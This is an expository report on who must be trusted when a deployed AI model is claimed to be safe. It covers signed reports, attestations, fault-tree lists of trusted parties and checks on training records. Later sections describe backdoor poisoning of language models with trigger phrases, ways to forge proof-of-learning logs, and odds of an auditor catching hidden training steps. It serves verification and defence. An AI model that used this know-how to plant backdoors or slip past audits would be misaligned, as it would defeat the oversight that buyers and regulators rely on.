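# Who must be trusted when a deployed AI model is said to be safe

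## What does it mean to trust someone for a safety claim?

Companies that train large AI models publish statements about how those models behave, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests or whether it can break into a computer network. A safety claim is a statement of this kind that is specific enough to check and reaches people who cannot see the evidence themselves. Customers, regulators and journalists act on these claims, but very few could repeat the tests. The developer, which trains the model and makes the claim, usually holds the test questions, the transcripts and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds). Everyone else has to trust someone about at least one step between the test and the product.

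In an invented example, a developer announces, "With its safeguards on, model M complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in our tests." The safeguards are the filters and other measures meant to make M refuse them. A cloud host sells access to M, an outside evaluator has examined it, and a certificate covers it.

A buyer who reads the announcement relies on the developer to have run the tests it describes and counted the results honestly. The buyer relies on the host, which runs the model for customers, to serve the same M that the developer tested, with the same safeguards switched on. The buyer also relies on the evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or examines evidence about it, to look closely enough to catch a wrong figure. An auditor does a related job, using non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Finally, the buyer trusts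 that the certifier, which issues a formal statement that something conforms to a standard, would have refused the certificate if the developer had fallen short.

These parties know and control different things. According to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, developers have privileged knowledge of their models, while the firms that deploy a model decide the setting in which people use it. Deployers may also fine-tune the model (train it further), which can make it less or more dangerous. So a developer can be right about M even if customers are using a changed version with the same name.

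*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of the problem. It grew out of a 2019 workshop of people from universities, AI companies and civil society. Many AI companies had by then adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether anybody followed them. Brundage and colleagues asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out false and whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and argument. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, from third-party auditing to secure hardware. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, employed some of the co-authors and said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

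Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, although society mostly cares about the general ones. For example, the claim about M names a condition, a number and a set of tests, so the test records could refute it. The broader claim "M is safe" is closer to what the buyer wants to know, but no record could refute it. Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that people may never check a checkable claim, and that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to get it corrected.

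### Trusted and trustworthy

*What Is Security Engineering?* (Anderson, 2020) takes its definition of trust from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency: a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy (the statement of what the system must protect), and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. This differs from ordinary speech, where to trust someone is to think well of them. Anderson's example is an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. The employee is trusted, because he is in a position to do the damage, but he is not trustworthy.

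*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) more bluntly describes trusted components as "those that can hurt you". Gollmann recounts that specialists in the 1980s kept "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they would not fail. This differs slightly from Anderson's definition, and the difference matters for M. The developer's test team may be reliable, but a buyer can act only on evidence that it is, and so cannot tell a careful developer that shows no records from a careless one.

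Gollmann would rather drop the word "trust", because a general audience will hear its everyday meaning whatever specialists intend. He has a point, since calling M's certifier "trusted" sounds like praise, when in the security sense it is closer to a warning that the safety claim depends on the certifier.

The security sense goes with an older idea, the trusted computing base, which is the part of a computer that must work correctly for the computer to be secure. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, which Gollmann quotes, defined it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) emphasizes keeping the base small, so that security depends on a little hardware and software and the much larger remainder can misbehave without harm. Its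 example is a digitally signed message. The storage and the network that deliver the message don't have to be trusted, because the recipient's check of the signature will expose any tampering.

They add that components outside the base can still cause a well-designed system to wrongly refuse access, but not to wrongly grant it.

The same test applies to people and organisations. Suppose a web archive keeps a signed copy of the evaluator's report on M. If the archive loses the file, a buyer cannot confirm the claim but is not led to accept a false one. If the archive changes a figure, the signature check fails. The archive is therefore outside the base. The evaluator is inside it, because if it overlooks a miscount, the buyer could accept a false figure.

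A trusted party, then, is one whose error or dishonesty, alone or together with others, could make a false safety claim pass as verified. The words "together with others" are there for a reason. If the evaluator really reruns the developer's tests, a false figure survives only when both of them fail, and both remain trusted parties even though neither could do the damage alone. (A smallest group whose joint failure is enough is a failure set; finding all of them takes a method of its own.)

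*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* emphasizes that trust is always trust for something, and whether a party must be trusted can depend on the exact claim. Taken literally, the sentence about M only reports what happened in the developer's tests. It would stay true if the host served a different model to every customer, so the host doesn't need to be trusted for it. But hardly anyone buys a model just because of past test results. Buyers must also trust the host because they read the sentence as describing the deployed system as users meet it. That system includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator gives the model), the filters, the routing of requests between models, the tools and the numerical precision.

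A reader gets from the historical sentence to the practical one through a series of links, each a step that must hold for the claim to be true of the deployed system. Two examples are that the model served is the model tested and that the safeguards in the service are the safeguards in the test. Anderson describes what happens when people skip such steps. He counts six meanings of the word "system", from a single component to the whole arrangement with its staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly mean the single component, while businesses mostly mean the whole arrangement. He reports that vendors advertised many products as secure, some with a certificate, because the hardware was secure, and that these products broke badly once a particular application ran on them.

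### Provenance, integrity and truth

Somebody who asks whether the test report on M is "genuine" may be asking where it came from (provenance), whether anyone has altered it since (integrity), or whether its claims about M are true. All three questions apply to the model as well as to the report. M's provenance is the record of its data, code, training steps and earlier models, and of who handled them. Engineers have good, cheap tools for checking integrity and some parts of provenance, so it is tempting to treat passing those checks as if it showed that the claims are true.

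The simplest of the tools is the hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct two different files that share a digest. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang), the US government's specification of these functions, gives their purpose as detecting whether a message has changed since someone computed its digest. If the developer publishes the digest of M's weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute it and compare. A match shows that the two files are identical, but not who made the file or whether the model in it refuses anything.

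A digital signature adds a name. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a report *m*, the signer's software hashes it and combines the digest with the private key:

σ = Sign(private key, hash(*m*))

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, hash(*m*), σ), which returns yes or no. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, a yes means that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assurances depend on the private key having stayed private and on the public key belonging to the organisation named on it, so whoever vouches for the key must be trusted too.

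Suppose that M complied with 80 of 1,000 harmful requests in the developer's tests, but an employee enters 8, by mistake or on purpose. The report then gives a rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 8%. The developer signs the report, the host posts it, and a buyer downloads it and checks the signature. The check passes because the developer did sign this report and nobody has changed it since. It can't detect that the figure was already wrong when the developer signed it. If an archivist later corrected the figure, the check would fail.

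The signature is still useful. It stops the host or anyone else from quietly improving the number, and makes it hard for the developer to deny later that it published 0.8%. Once the transcripts come out, a critic can hold the developer to that figure, but somebody has to look at the transcripts first.

Lampson and colleagues built the same restraint into a formal logic. Its basic formula is "A says s", where A is a person, a machine or a key and s is a statement. Their rule for inferring s from "A says s" applies only when s authorises another party to speak for A. We therefore can't infer anything about M from "the developer says that M complied with 0.8% of requests". Likewise, if A quotes B, B may never have made the statement, since A "could be mistaken or lying". A certificate that cites an evaluator's report has this structure, and it can carry a valid signature from everyone involved.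 If the evaluator only read the developer's summary table, the signatures of the developer, the evaluator and the certifier all depend on the developer's count.

Anderson gives the example of a police officer who seals a forged cheque in an evidence bag. This preserves the cheque's integrity, but the cheque is still forged. Anderson also imagines a country where cheques expire after six months. A seven-month-old cheque there can be intact and properly signed but worthless. A safety report goes out of date in a similar way when the developer replaces the snapshot (one fixed version of a model) that the report describes and sells the new one under the old name.

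People who design provenance systems say much the same about their own work. C2PA is an industry coalition that specifies "Content Credentials", signed records of where a photograph, recording or document came from and what happened to it. C2PA (2025) states that the credentials show whether the provenance data is well formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. Where part of a file's history is missing, C2PA advises that people can still trust the file based on who signed the latest credential. That may be reasonable for a photograph from a known news agency, but it makes trust in the file depend entirely on trust in the signer.

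### Attestations, system cards and safety cases

An attestation is a signed statement that something is true. An evaluator's signed letter confirming that it tested M in May is an attestation, so everything above about signatures applies to it. In remote attestation, a piece of hardware signs a statement about the software running on that machine. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, sets out the roles. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" checks the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester.

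For M, the attester would be the host's server, and the evidence might include the digest of the weights it has loaded. The verifier would compare this with the digest of the weights the evaluator tested, and the buyer would be the relying party. This check could support the claim that the model served is the one tested, which a signature on a report cannot do. It still requires trust in others, including the verifier. It ultimately depends on what the industry calls roots of trust, which the official glossary, quoted by Gollmann, defines as components that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour. This report later discusses how far such hardware, including the secure enclave (a sealed-off area of a processor), can replace people as trusted parties.

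System cards and safety cases are documents in which a developer tries to persuade readers that its claims are true. Neither is a cryptographic object. A developer publishes a system card alongside a model to describe the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it put in place. The sentence about M would typically appear in a system card. The developer writes the card, chooses what goes in, and reports its own numbers.

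*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. Brundage and colleagues describe a version common in aviation, nuclear power and defence, in which a top-level claim rests on subclaims, and arguments link each subclaim to its evidence. Regulators often require such a case before they grant a safety certificate, and the process then includes independent challenge and review.

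For M, the top-level claim might be that the service is safe enough to sell to the public. One subclaim might be that the compliance rate is below 1%, with the test transcripts as evidence. Another might be that the host serves the snapshot the developer tested. In this framework, an assumption is a claim that someone asserts without justification. If the developer writes "the host serves the tested snapshot" and offers no support, the buyer can at least see that the host is a trusted party. A system card can omit this claim, but the buyer still depends on the host just as much.

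## How can all the parties behind a claim be listed?

A buyer of M can find the trusted parties by adapting fault tree analysis, a method that grew out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how it works at NASA. The analyst names one undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards through its causes. Here the undesired event is that a buyer makes every check a buyer can make and still accepts a false claim.

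Applied to a safety claim, the procedure has five steps:

1. State the claim with its exact snapshot, configuration and date.
2. Split it into links.
3. For each link, ask who supplies the evidence, who could alter it and who would notice.
4. Replace every checking tool by the parties it rests on, and repeat until only assumptions that the reader accepts remain.
5. Write down the failure sets.

### Stating the claim and splitting it

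In its sentence about M, the developer doesn't specify which version, safeguards or tests it means. A more useful sentence for a buyer, with invented details, could be: "On 1 October 2026, the service that the host sells as M runs snapshot M-3 with system prompt 12, filter 4 and 8-bit precision. It complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of the kinds in test set T, and an accredited body has examined and certified it." Each detail matters. If the developer left out the filter version, for example, the host could switch to a weaker filter and the sentence would still be true.

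This claim depends on seven conditions. The training record must be accurate, because if the developer trained M on the questions in T, a good score on T would be weak evidence of how M handles similar questions. The developer must have tested M-3 and not some other snapshot. Somebody must have run the tests properly and scored them correctly. The report must not leave out a worse result from another run. The host must serve M-3 with the safeguards used in the test, and all of this must still be true on the date in the claim. Lastly, the certifier must have examined M.

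*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) offers a longer checklist for the technical links. It separates training claims (which data, code and settings went into a run) from release claims (the model's digest, its file format, the results of security scans), and matches each to a kind of evidence. It is a position paper and reports no trials yet. It proposes a checkpoint that quarantines a model if the evidence for it is insufficient. A buyer can similarly treat a blank in the list as an open problem.

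The question of who would notice a fault is the easiest to answer carelessly. Someone who could detect a fault in principle counts only if they would look, recognise it, and tell the buyer.

### Replacing tools by the parties behind them

Lists of safeguards tend to be full of tools, such as a matching digest or a hardware attestation. Only the people who made and run these tools can be honest or dishonest. If a buyer compares the digest of M's weights with the published one, the result depends on whoever wrote the hashing program and whoever wrote the compiler that translated its source code into machine code.

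*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how far back the list of parties can go. It was the Turing Award lecture of Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. He began by explaining that a program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any amount of extra material, and that a compiler can contain something that no longer appears in its source. His example of the second is the vertical tab, a non-printing character. To make the compiler handle it, a programmer must first write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling that version once, the programmer can remove the number, because the working compiler now contains it and will pass it on to every later version.

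Thompson then combined the two. He altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a back door that accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have become suspicious, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After compiling the altered source once, he could restore the original source. Every later compiler built with the altered one would still carry the back door, but no source code would show it.

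Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from running untrusted code. He could also have attacked another program that processes programs, he said, or even hardware microcode, where a bug would be harder still to find. In the lecture's subtitle, he suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

For M, this means that an evaluator who reads every line of the scoring program still depends on the people who wrote its compiler. The evaluator also depends on the people who made the processor, and the list has no natural end. The buyer has to stop somewhere, and should write down where and why. It seems reasonable to assume that nobody has sabotaged a widely used compiler to miscount M's refusals, because the saboteur would have had to foresee the scoring program. Someone could also score the transcripts again with unrelated software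 on another manufacturer's machine, so that a saboteur would have to corrupt both. A doctoral dissertation, cited in a margin note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, describes a more systematic defence.

In practice, this step mostly adds ordinary companies that nobody had thought of as part of the claim. Suppose that M's developer and evaluator ran the requests in T separately, but used the same grading model, bought from a third company, to decide which answers counted as refusals. The grading company then belongs on the list. If the host's servers also produce a hardware attestation of the weights they have loaded, the list needs the chip maker and the company that checks the signed evidence, because the attestation depends on both.

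### When one failure is enough

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains the logic of fault trees using two kinds of gate. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of the events below it occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur.

Every link in M's claim has to hold, so an OR gate joins them, and one bad party at any link can be enough. An AND gate applies where two parties check the same thing independently. For the scoring of M's tests, the two gates combine like this:

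scoring is wrong = (developer fails AND evaluator fails) OR grading company fails

A cut set is any set of basic events (events that the analyst doesn't break down further) that brings about the undesired event. *BFL* (2022) defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a cut set. For the scoring link, the developer, the evaluator and the host together form a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the developer and the evaluator form one without the host. The minimal cut sets are {developer, evaluator} and {grading company}. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that "minimal failure set" might be a more descriptive name. A failure set is the same idea with parties in place of events.

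*BFL* also defines a counterpart, the minimal path set, which is a smallest group whose members can prevent the undesired event by all working correctly. The scoring link has two of these, {developer, grading company} and {evaluator, grading company}. A buyer who trusts the evaluator and the grading company therefore doesn't need to trust the developer's count.

The AND gate is justified only if the two checks are independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a system with several identical valves, where one manufacturing defect can disable them all. Similarly, a flaw in the shared grading model could make both counts of M's refusals wrong. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommend combining imperfect verification tools so that they address each other's weaknesses, which works only if the weaknesses differ.

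When any one of many bodies may vouch for something, an OR gate joins them, and the arrangement is only as strong as its weakest member. The web worked this way in 2011. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority, which vouches that a public key belongs to that site. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that browsers trusted about 600 authorities, and that any of them could vouch for any website.

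One of the 600 was DigiNotar, a Dutch company. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reports the security firm Fox-IT's finding that intruders were active there from mid-June to late July and produced 531 fraudulent certificates, including some for Google, Skype and the CIA. In August about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, queried DigiNotar's server about a false Google certificate. This suggests that somebody was intercepting those users' connections to Google, though ENISA cautions that the number is only an indication. Users could not protect themselves by switching to a safer authority, because their browsers would still accept a certificate from the least safe one.

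DigiNotar also shows that a list of parties can be wrong about who would notice a failure. The company's staff found 128 of the false certificates in a routine check on 19 July and revoked them, but the company didn't promptly tell its customers or the government. The Google certificate became public in late August, after Chrome warned a user in Iran, who posted about it in a Google forum. Prins reports that DigiNotar's own records contained no trace of this certificate, so nobody could tell how many others existed, and browser makers had to stop accepting the authority altogether. A list like M's would also have been wrong to say that the auditor would notice. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, yet Fox-IT found no antivirus software on the servers it investigated and one weak password that opened all the certificate servers.

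Requiring more than one party to vouch for a claim changes the failure sets. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) describes a gate that passes a failure upwards when at least k of N events occur. With 600 authorities and k = 1, there are 600 failure sets with one member each. If browsers demanded certificates from two authorities, k would be 2, and there would be 600 × 599 / 2 = 179,700 failure sets with two members each. The system would probably be safer despite the longer list, because two authorities would have to fail over the same website. The number of failure sets is therefore a poor measure of risk, which also depends on how likely each failure is. The later ranking of links covers likelihood.

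### The list for M

In the example, the developer also bought some of M's training data from a supplier. The evaluator ran its tests through access that the developer set up, so the developer controlled which snapshot the evaluator tested. Buyers accept a certificate from any of three certifiers, who work mainly from documents.

| Link | Who supplies the evidence | Who could alter or spoil it | Who would notice | Failure sets |
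|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training record is accurate, and nobody planted hidden behaviour | Developer | Developer, data supplier | Perhaps nobody | {developer}, {data supplier} |
| The tests ran on M-3 | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside the developer | {developer} |
| The test run and scoring are correct | Developer, evaluator | Developer, evaluator, grading company | Evaluator, for the developer's miscounts only | {developer, evaluator}, {grading company} |
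| The report omits no worse result | Developer | Developer | The developer's own staff | {developer} |
| The host serves the weights of M-3 | Host, through a hardware attestation | Host, with help from the chip maker or the attestation checker | Buyer, if the attestation is sound | {host, chip maker}, {host, attestation checker} |
| The host uses the tested prompt, filter and precision | Host | Host | Perhaps nobody | {host} |
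| All this still holds on 1 October | Developer, host | Developer, host | Perhaps nobody | {developer}, {host} |
| An accredited body examined M | Certifier | Certifier | The certifier's accreditor, perhaps | {certifier 1}, {certifier 2}, {certifier 3} |

The link about the served system takes two rows because the attestation covers only the weights. The data supplier appears alone because a model can carry a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors, so a supplier might plant one that the developer cannot reliably find.

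The buyer gets the failure sets for the whole claim by joining all the rows with OR and removing every set that contains a smaller one, because "X or (X and Y)" is equivalent to X. The set {developer} makes {developer, evaluator} redundant, and {host} does the same for both longer sets that include the host. Seven sets remain, each with one member: the developer, the data supplier, the grading company, the host and the three certifiers.

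The evaluator, the chip maker and the attestation checker have all dropped off the list, because a dishonest developer or host can make the safety claim false without any failure on their part. The developer can give a careful evaluator a better-behaved snapshot of the model, and the host can serve the right weights with a genuine attestation but turn off the filter. However, a proper fault tree lists events, not parties. If the developer's staff make an honest mistake in counting, the wrong figure reaches the buyer only if the evaluator misses it too. "Developer miscounts, evaluator overlooks it" is therefore still a minimal cut set, and the evaluator is still a trusted party.

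So M's evaluator protects the buyer against honest miscounts but not against fraud. Making the list both ways is useful because a buyer who sees only the shorter version might wrongly conclude that the evaluator is useless. The shorter version shows that, to prevent the developer from deceiving buyers on its own, independent parties would have to cover all four links at which the developer now appears alone, since a dishonest developer could use any link left uncovered.

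### How this differs from a safety case

A safety case is an argument, built from subclaims and evidence, that things will go right, while a fault tree lists ways they could go wrong. The two are logically close. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that an analyst can turn any fault tree into a "success tree", which shows how to prevent the undesired event and contains equivalent information. The conversion swaps the ANDs and ORs, so M's scoring is right if the grading company works properly AND at least one of the developer and the evaluator does.

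The listing procedure differs from a safety case in what the reader must ask about the evidence. In a safety case, the subclaim "the host serves M-3" might rest on a signed letter from the host. A reviewer would ask whether the letter supports the subclaim, and it does. Someone following the listing procedure would ask who wrote the letter and whether anyone else could tell if it were false. A thorough reviewer of a safety case would ask these questions too, but the format doesn't require them.

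The list can't replace a safety case, though. It doesn't cover whether a 1% compliance rate is low enough, or whether the requests in T resemble what criminals would ask. M could be too dangerous to sell even if every party on its list were honest and competent. A sensible buyer would first read the developer's safety case, if there is one, and then use the list to go through its subclaims one by one.

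### What the list can leave out

The procedure works badly on vague claims. Each event in a fault tree either happens or doesn't, but no record could refute a claim like "M is safe", so the buyer has no definite event to work back from. If the developer won't say which snapshot it means, the buyer can't complete the first step.

A buyer can list only the parties they know about. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may not know about anyone further along the chain. M's buyer knows the host and has read about the developer, but has probably never heard of the data supplier. Cobbe and colleagues add that supply chains keep changing, and that the companies involved can differ each time a service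 is used, so even a complete list would go out of date. One cloud provider may also serve several companies in the same chain. If the evaluator and the host rent servers from the same provider, two checks that look independent may share a weakness.

Public information can supply only part of the list. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used automated searches to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They found about 9,700 organisations, but they say the map is incomplete because public documents omit private deals and coverage is best around the large providers. A buyer could use the map to find organisations to ask about, but not to confirm that none are missing.

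Missing links are harder to spot than missing parties. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. Suppose T consists of single questions in English, while M's customers hold long conversations in many languages. If nobody writes down "M behaves in long conversations as it does with single questions", the table has no row for that assumption and the buyer has no reason to ask who checked it. The best remedy is probably for several people to draw up the list separately, including someone who wants the claim to fail.

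*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the way different suppliers' technologies interact rather than from any one supplier's decision. For example, M's filter and search tool might each work as intended, but the filter never reads what the search tool returns. Cobbe and colleagues also note that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold for the combined system. The list therefore needs a row for the combination, and often nobody will have supplied evidence for it.

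Cobbe and colleagues asked who should answer for what an AI system does, to whom, and with what consequences, while M's buyer is asking who must be trusted. These questions can have different answers. The grading company could make the claim about M unreliable without being accountable to M's buyers. The law may also hold someone responsible who cannot know the facts. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because it could make a business customer answer for training and testing that only the developer controlled. They feared that such customers would pretend to comply. If a customer signed a declaration of compliance for M, the buyer should trace it back to whoever supplied the facts, usually the developer.

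## Can an outsider check how a model was trained?

The first link in M's list is an accurate training record with no hidden behaviour behind it. Either the developer or the data supplier could break this link acting alone, and perhaps nobody would notice. Knowing what a complete record would contain helps in judging whether an outsider could detect the break.

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of data, works out how to shift the weights so that the model predicts that batch better, and shifts them slightly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, write step *i* as

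T_i: (S_{i−1}, x_i) → S_i

where x_i is the batch and S is the complete state of the run. The state includes more than the weights. It also covers the running averages that the training software keeps, the current size of the shifts, the state of the random number generator, and the place the run has reached in the data. Without these, an auditor who starts from the right weights may still get the next step wrong.

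In M's invented history, the developer also hired contractors to write example answers and rented processors from a compute provider. A record of M's training would need to get five things right:

| What the record must show | How it could be false | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supplier slips in harmful documents, or the developer leaves a dataset off the list | Data supplier, contractors, developer |
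| Code and settings | The developer publishes one script and runs another | Developer, compute provider |
| Starting model | The developer builds on another company's model and calls it its own | Developer |
| Order of steps | Somebody skips steps or adds some | Developer, compute provider |
| Resulting weights | Somebody swaps the file after training | Developer, compute provider, anyone who can write to the storage |

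The compute provider may have a motive to cheat the developer too. Xia and colleagues consider a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. That company could skip steps to save money, then invent the records. The client would receive a working model and a plausible graph of its progress, but neither would prove that the company had done the agreed training.

### Signed records

The easiest remedy is for developers to record how they trained a model and sign the record. Software companies already do this with a "bill of materials", an inventory of the components in a program. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI, so a developer can list a model's datasets, starting model, software libraries and settings in a form that other programs can read. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) objects that developers usually write such documentation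 by hand, so its statements are unverified. It also cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software.

In-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, records the steps as well as the parts. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. A verifier can then check that the output of one step is the input of the next. If somebody replaced M's data between the cleaning and training steps, the hashes would no longer match.

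Tan and colleagues propose to write a model's training claims as in-toto records and sign them with Sigstore, a public service for signing software. They would tie each claim to the digest of the model file, so that nobody could reuse the claim for a different file with the same name. As with the signed test report, though, the developer could sign a false list of datasets.

The checkpoint that Tan and colleagues describe uses such records when a company brings in a model from outside. It checks the file format, verifies any signatures, scans the accompanying code, and admits, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public website, in a format that allows hidden code to run when someone opens the file. The checkpoint quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the company also opens the file on an isolated test machine and the file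 tries to start unexpected programs or contact the internet, the checkpoint can block the model. This looks useful against malicious code, provided the company running the checkpoint enforces its own rules.

AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, produces the training record itself instead of leaving it to the developer. The developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings, and the platform does the training. It hashes every file, writes the bill of materials and signs it. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because they could use that code to falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects later changes to the data, the model or the results. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

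The buyer would then have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer for this link. That could be an improvement if the operator had no stake in the sale, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer agency could back such a platform. But anyone who stole the platform's signing key could forge records, and anyone who broke out of the isolated area used for training could corrupt the training process. The prototype handles only small jobs of a few standard types, so a company training a large language model with its own code could not use it as it stands.

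It also does nothing about the data supplier. Vandendriessche and colleagues say plainly that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will escape detection.

### Early attempts to prove the training

A signed record is still only somebody's account of what happened. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the developer supply evidence that an outsider can recompute. This evidence is meant to help a company show that it trained a model somebody else claims to own, or help a client check whether hired machines did the work.

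In their scheme, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals (each saved copy is a checkpoint) and logs which data it used in between. A verifier picks a checkpoint W_t, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the result W′_{t+k} with the developer's next checkpoint W_{t+k}. The verifier accepts if

d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because two honest runs of the same steps rarely give identical weights. To save effort, the verifier can repeat only the stretches where the weights moved most, on the theory that a forged log will contain suspicious jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model.

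Two groups soon undermined this argument. A group led by Zhang showed that a forger could invent a series of checkpoints with every gap smaller than δ. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with lax settings, which a verifier could tighten. They then built attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They also found that if a verifier checked only the largest movements, a forger could control which stretches got checked. The group, which included several of the original scheme's designers, concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training behaves.

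Proof-of-learning also guards against the wrong threat for a safety claim. It is meant to stop people from taking credit for a model they didn't pay to train. M's developer did pay to train M, but may have trained it on something it didn't disclose. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore aims for a stricter "proof of training data", which should hold even against a developer willing to spend more on the deception than on the training.

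Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For a piece of data *d* and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization(d, W) = average error on unseen data − error on d

When they trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), this score peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had seen *d* and then faded. A verifier can check for this peak, which is missing if the developer invented a checkpoint or averaged two real ones. The test needs about 1% of the data, and together with a check on data order it takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

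The check on data order stops a developer from constructing a convenient dataset after training. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would scramble the order, so a false dataset would no longer fit the checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the memory test can reveal when the developer left out data it claimed to use, but not when it added data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating a stretch of training does reveal additions. In one experiment they added 5% computer code to a single stretch, and the repeated run produced weights visibly far from the reported ones. But a modest addition to a few stretches would probably go undetected, because repeating every stretch would take too much computation. They say that the method cannot detect inserted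 backdoors and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data. The second limitation matters for M because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to refuse.

### How little data it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), suggests that the small additions that escape detection can be harmful. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They matched the amount of data to each model's size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

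The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, followed by a short trigger phrase and then gibberish. A poisoned model behaved normally until the phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Success here depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison.

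Producing gibberish is a mild harm, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for much larger models or subtler behaviour. But the team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. If M had such a backdoor, the announced compliance rate could be correct for every request in T but wrong for anyone who knew the phrase.

If the data supplier planted the documents, they are part of the declared dataset. Every hash matches, and an auditor who repeated the whole of M's training would get the same poisoned model. Somebody would have to find the documents by reading the data. If instead the developer added them secretly, an auditor who repeats training steps has a chance. Xia and colleagues give the formula. When *k* of N steps are false and an auditor checks *s* steps at random, the probability of catching at least one is

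P = 1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the auditor catches a single false step 5% of the time, five false steps about 23% of the time, and ten about 41%. A developer who spread 250 documents over 250 steps of a long run would face about a 92% chance of discovery by an auditor who checked 1% of the steps. If the developer put them all in one step, the chance would fall to 1%, though the poison might then work less well.

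### Why training is hard to repeat

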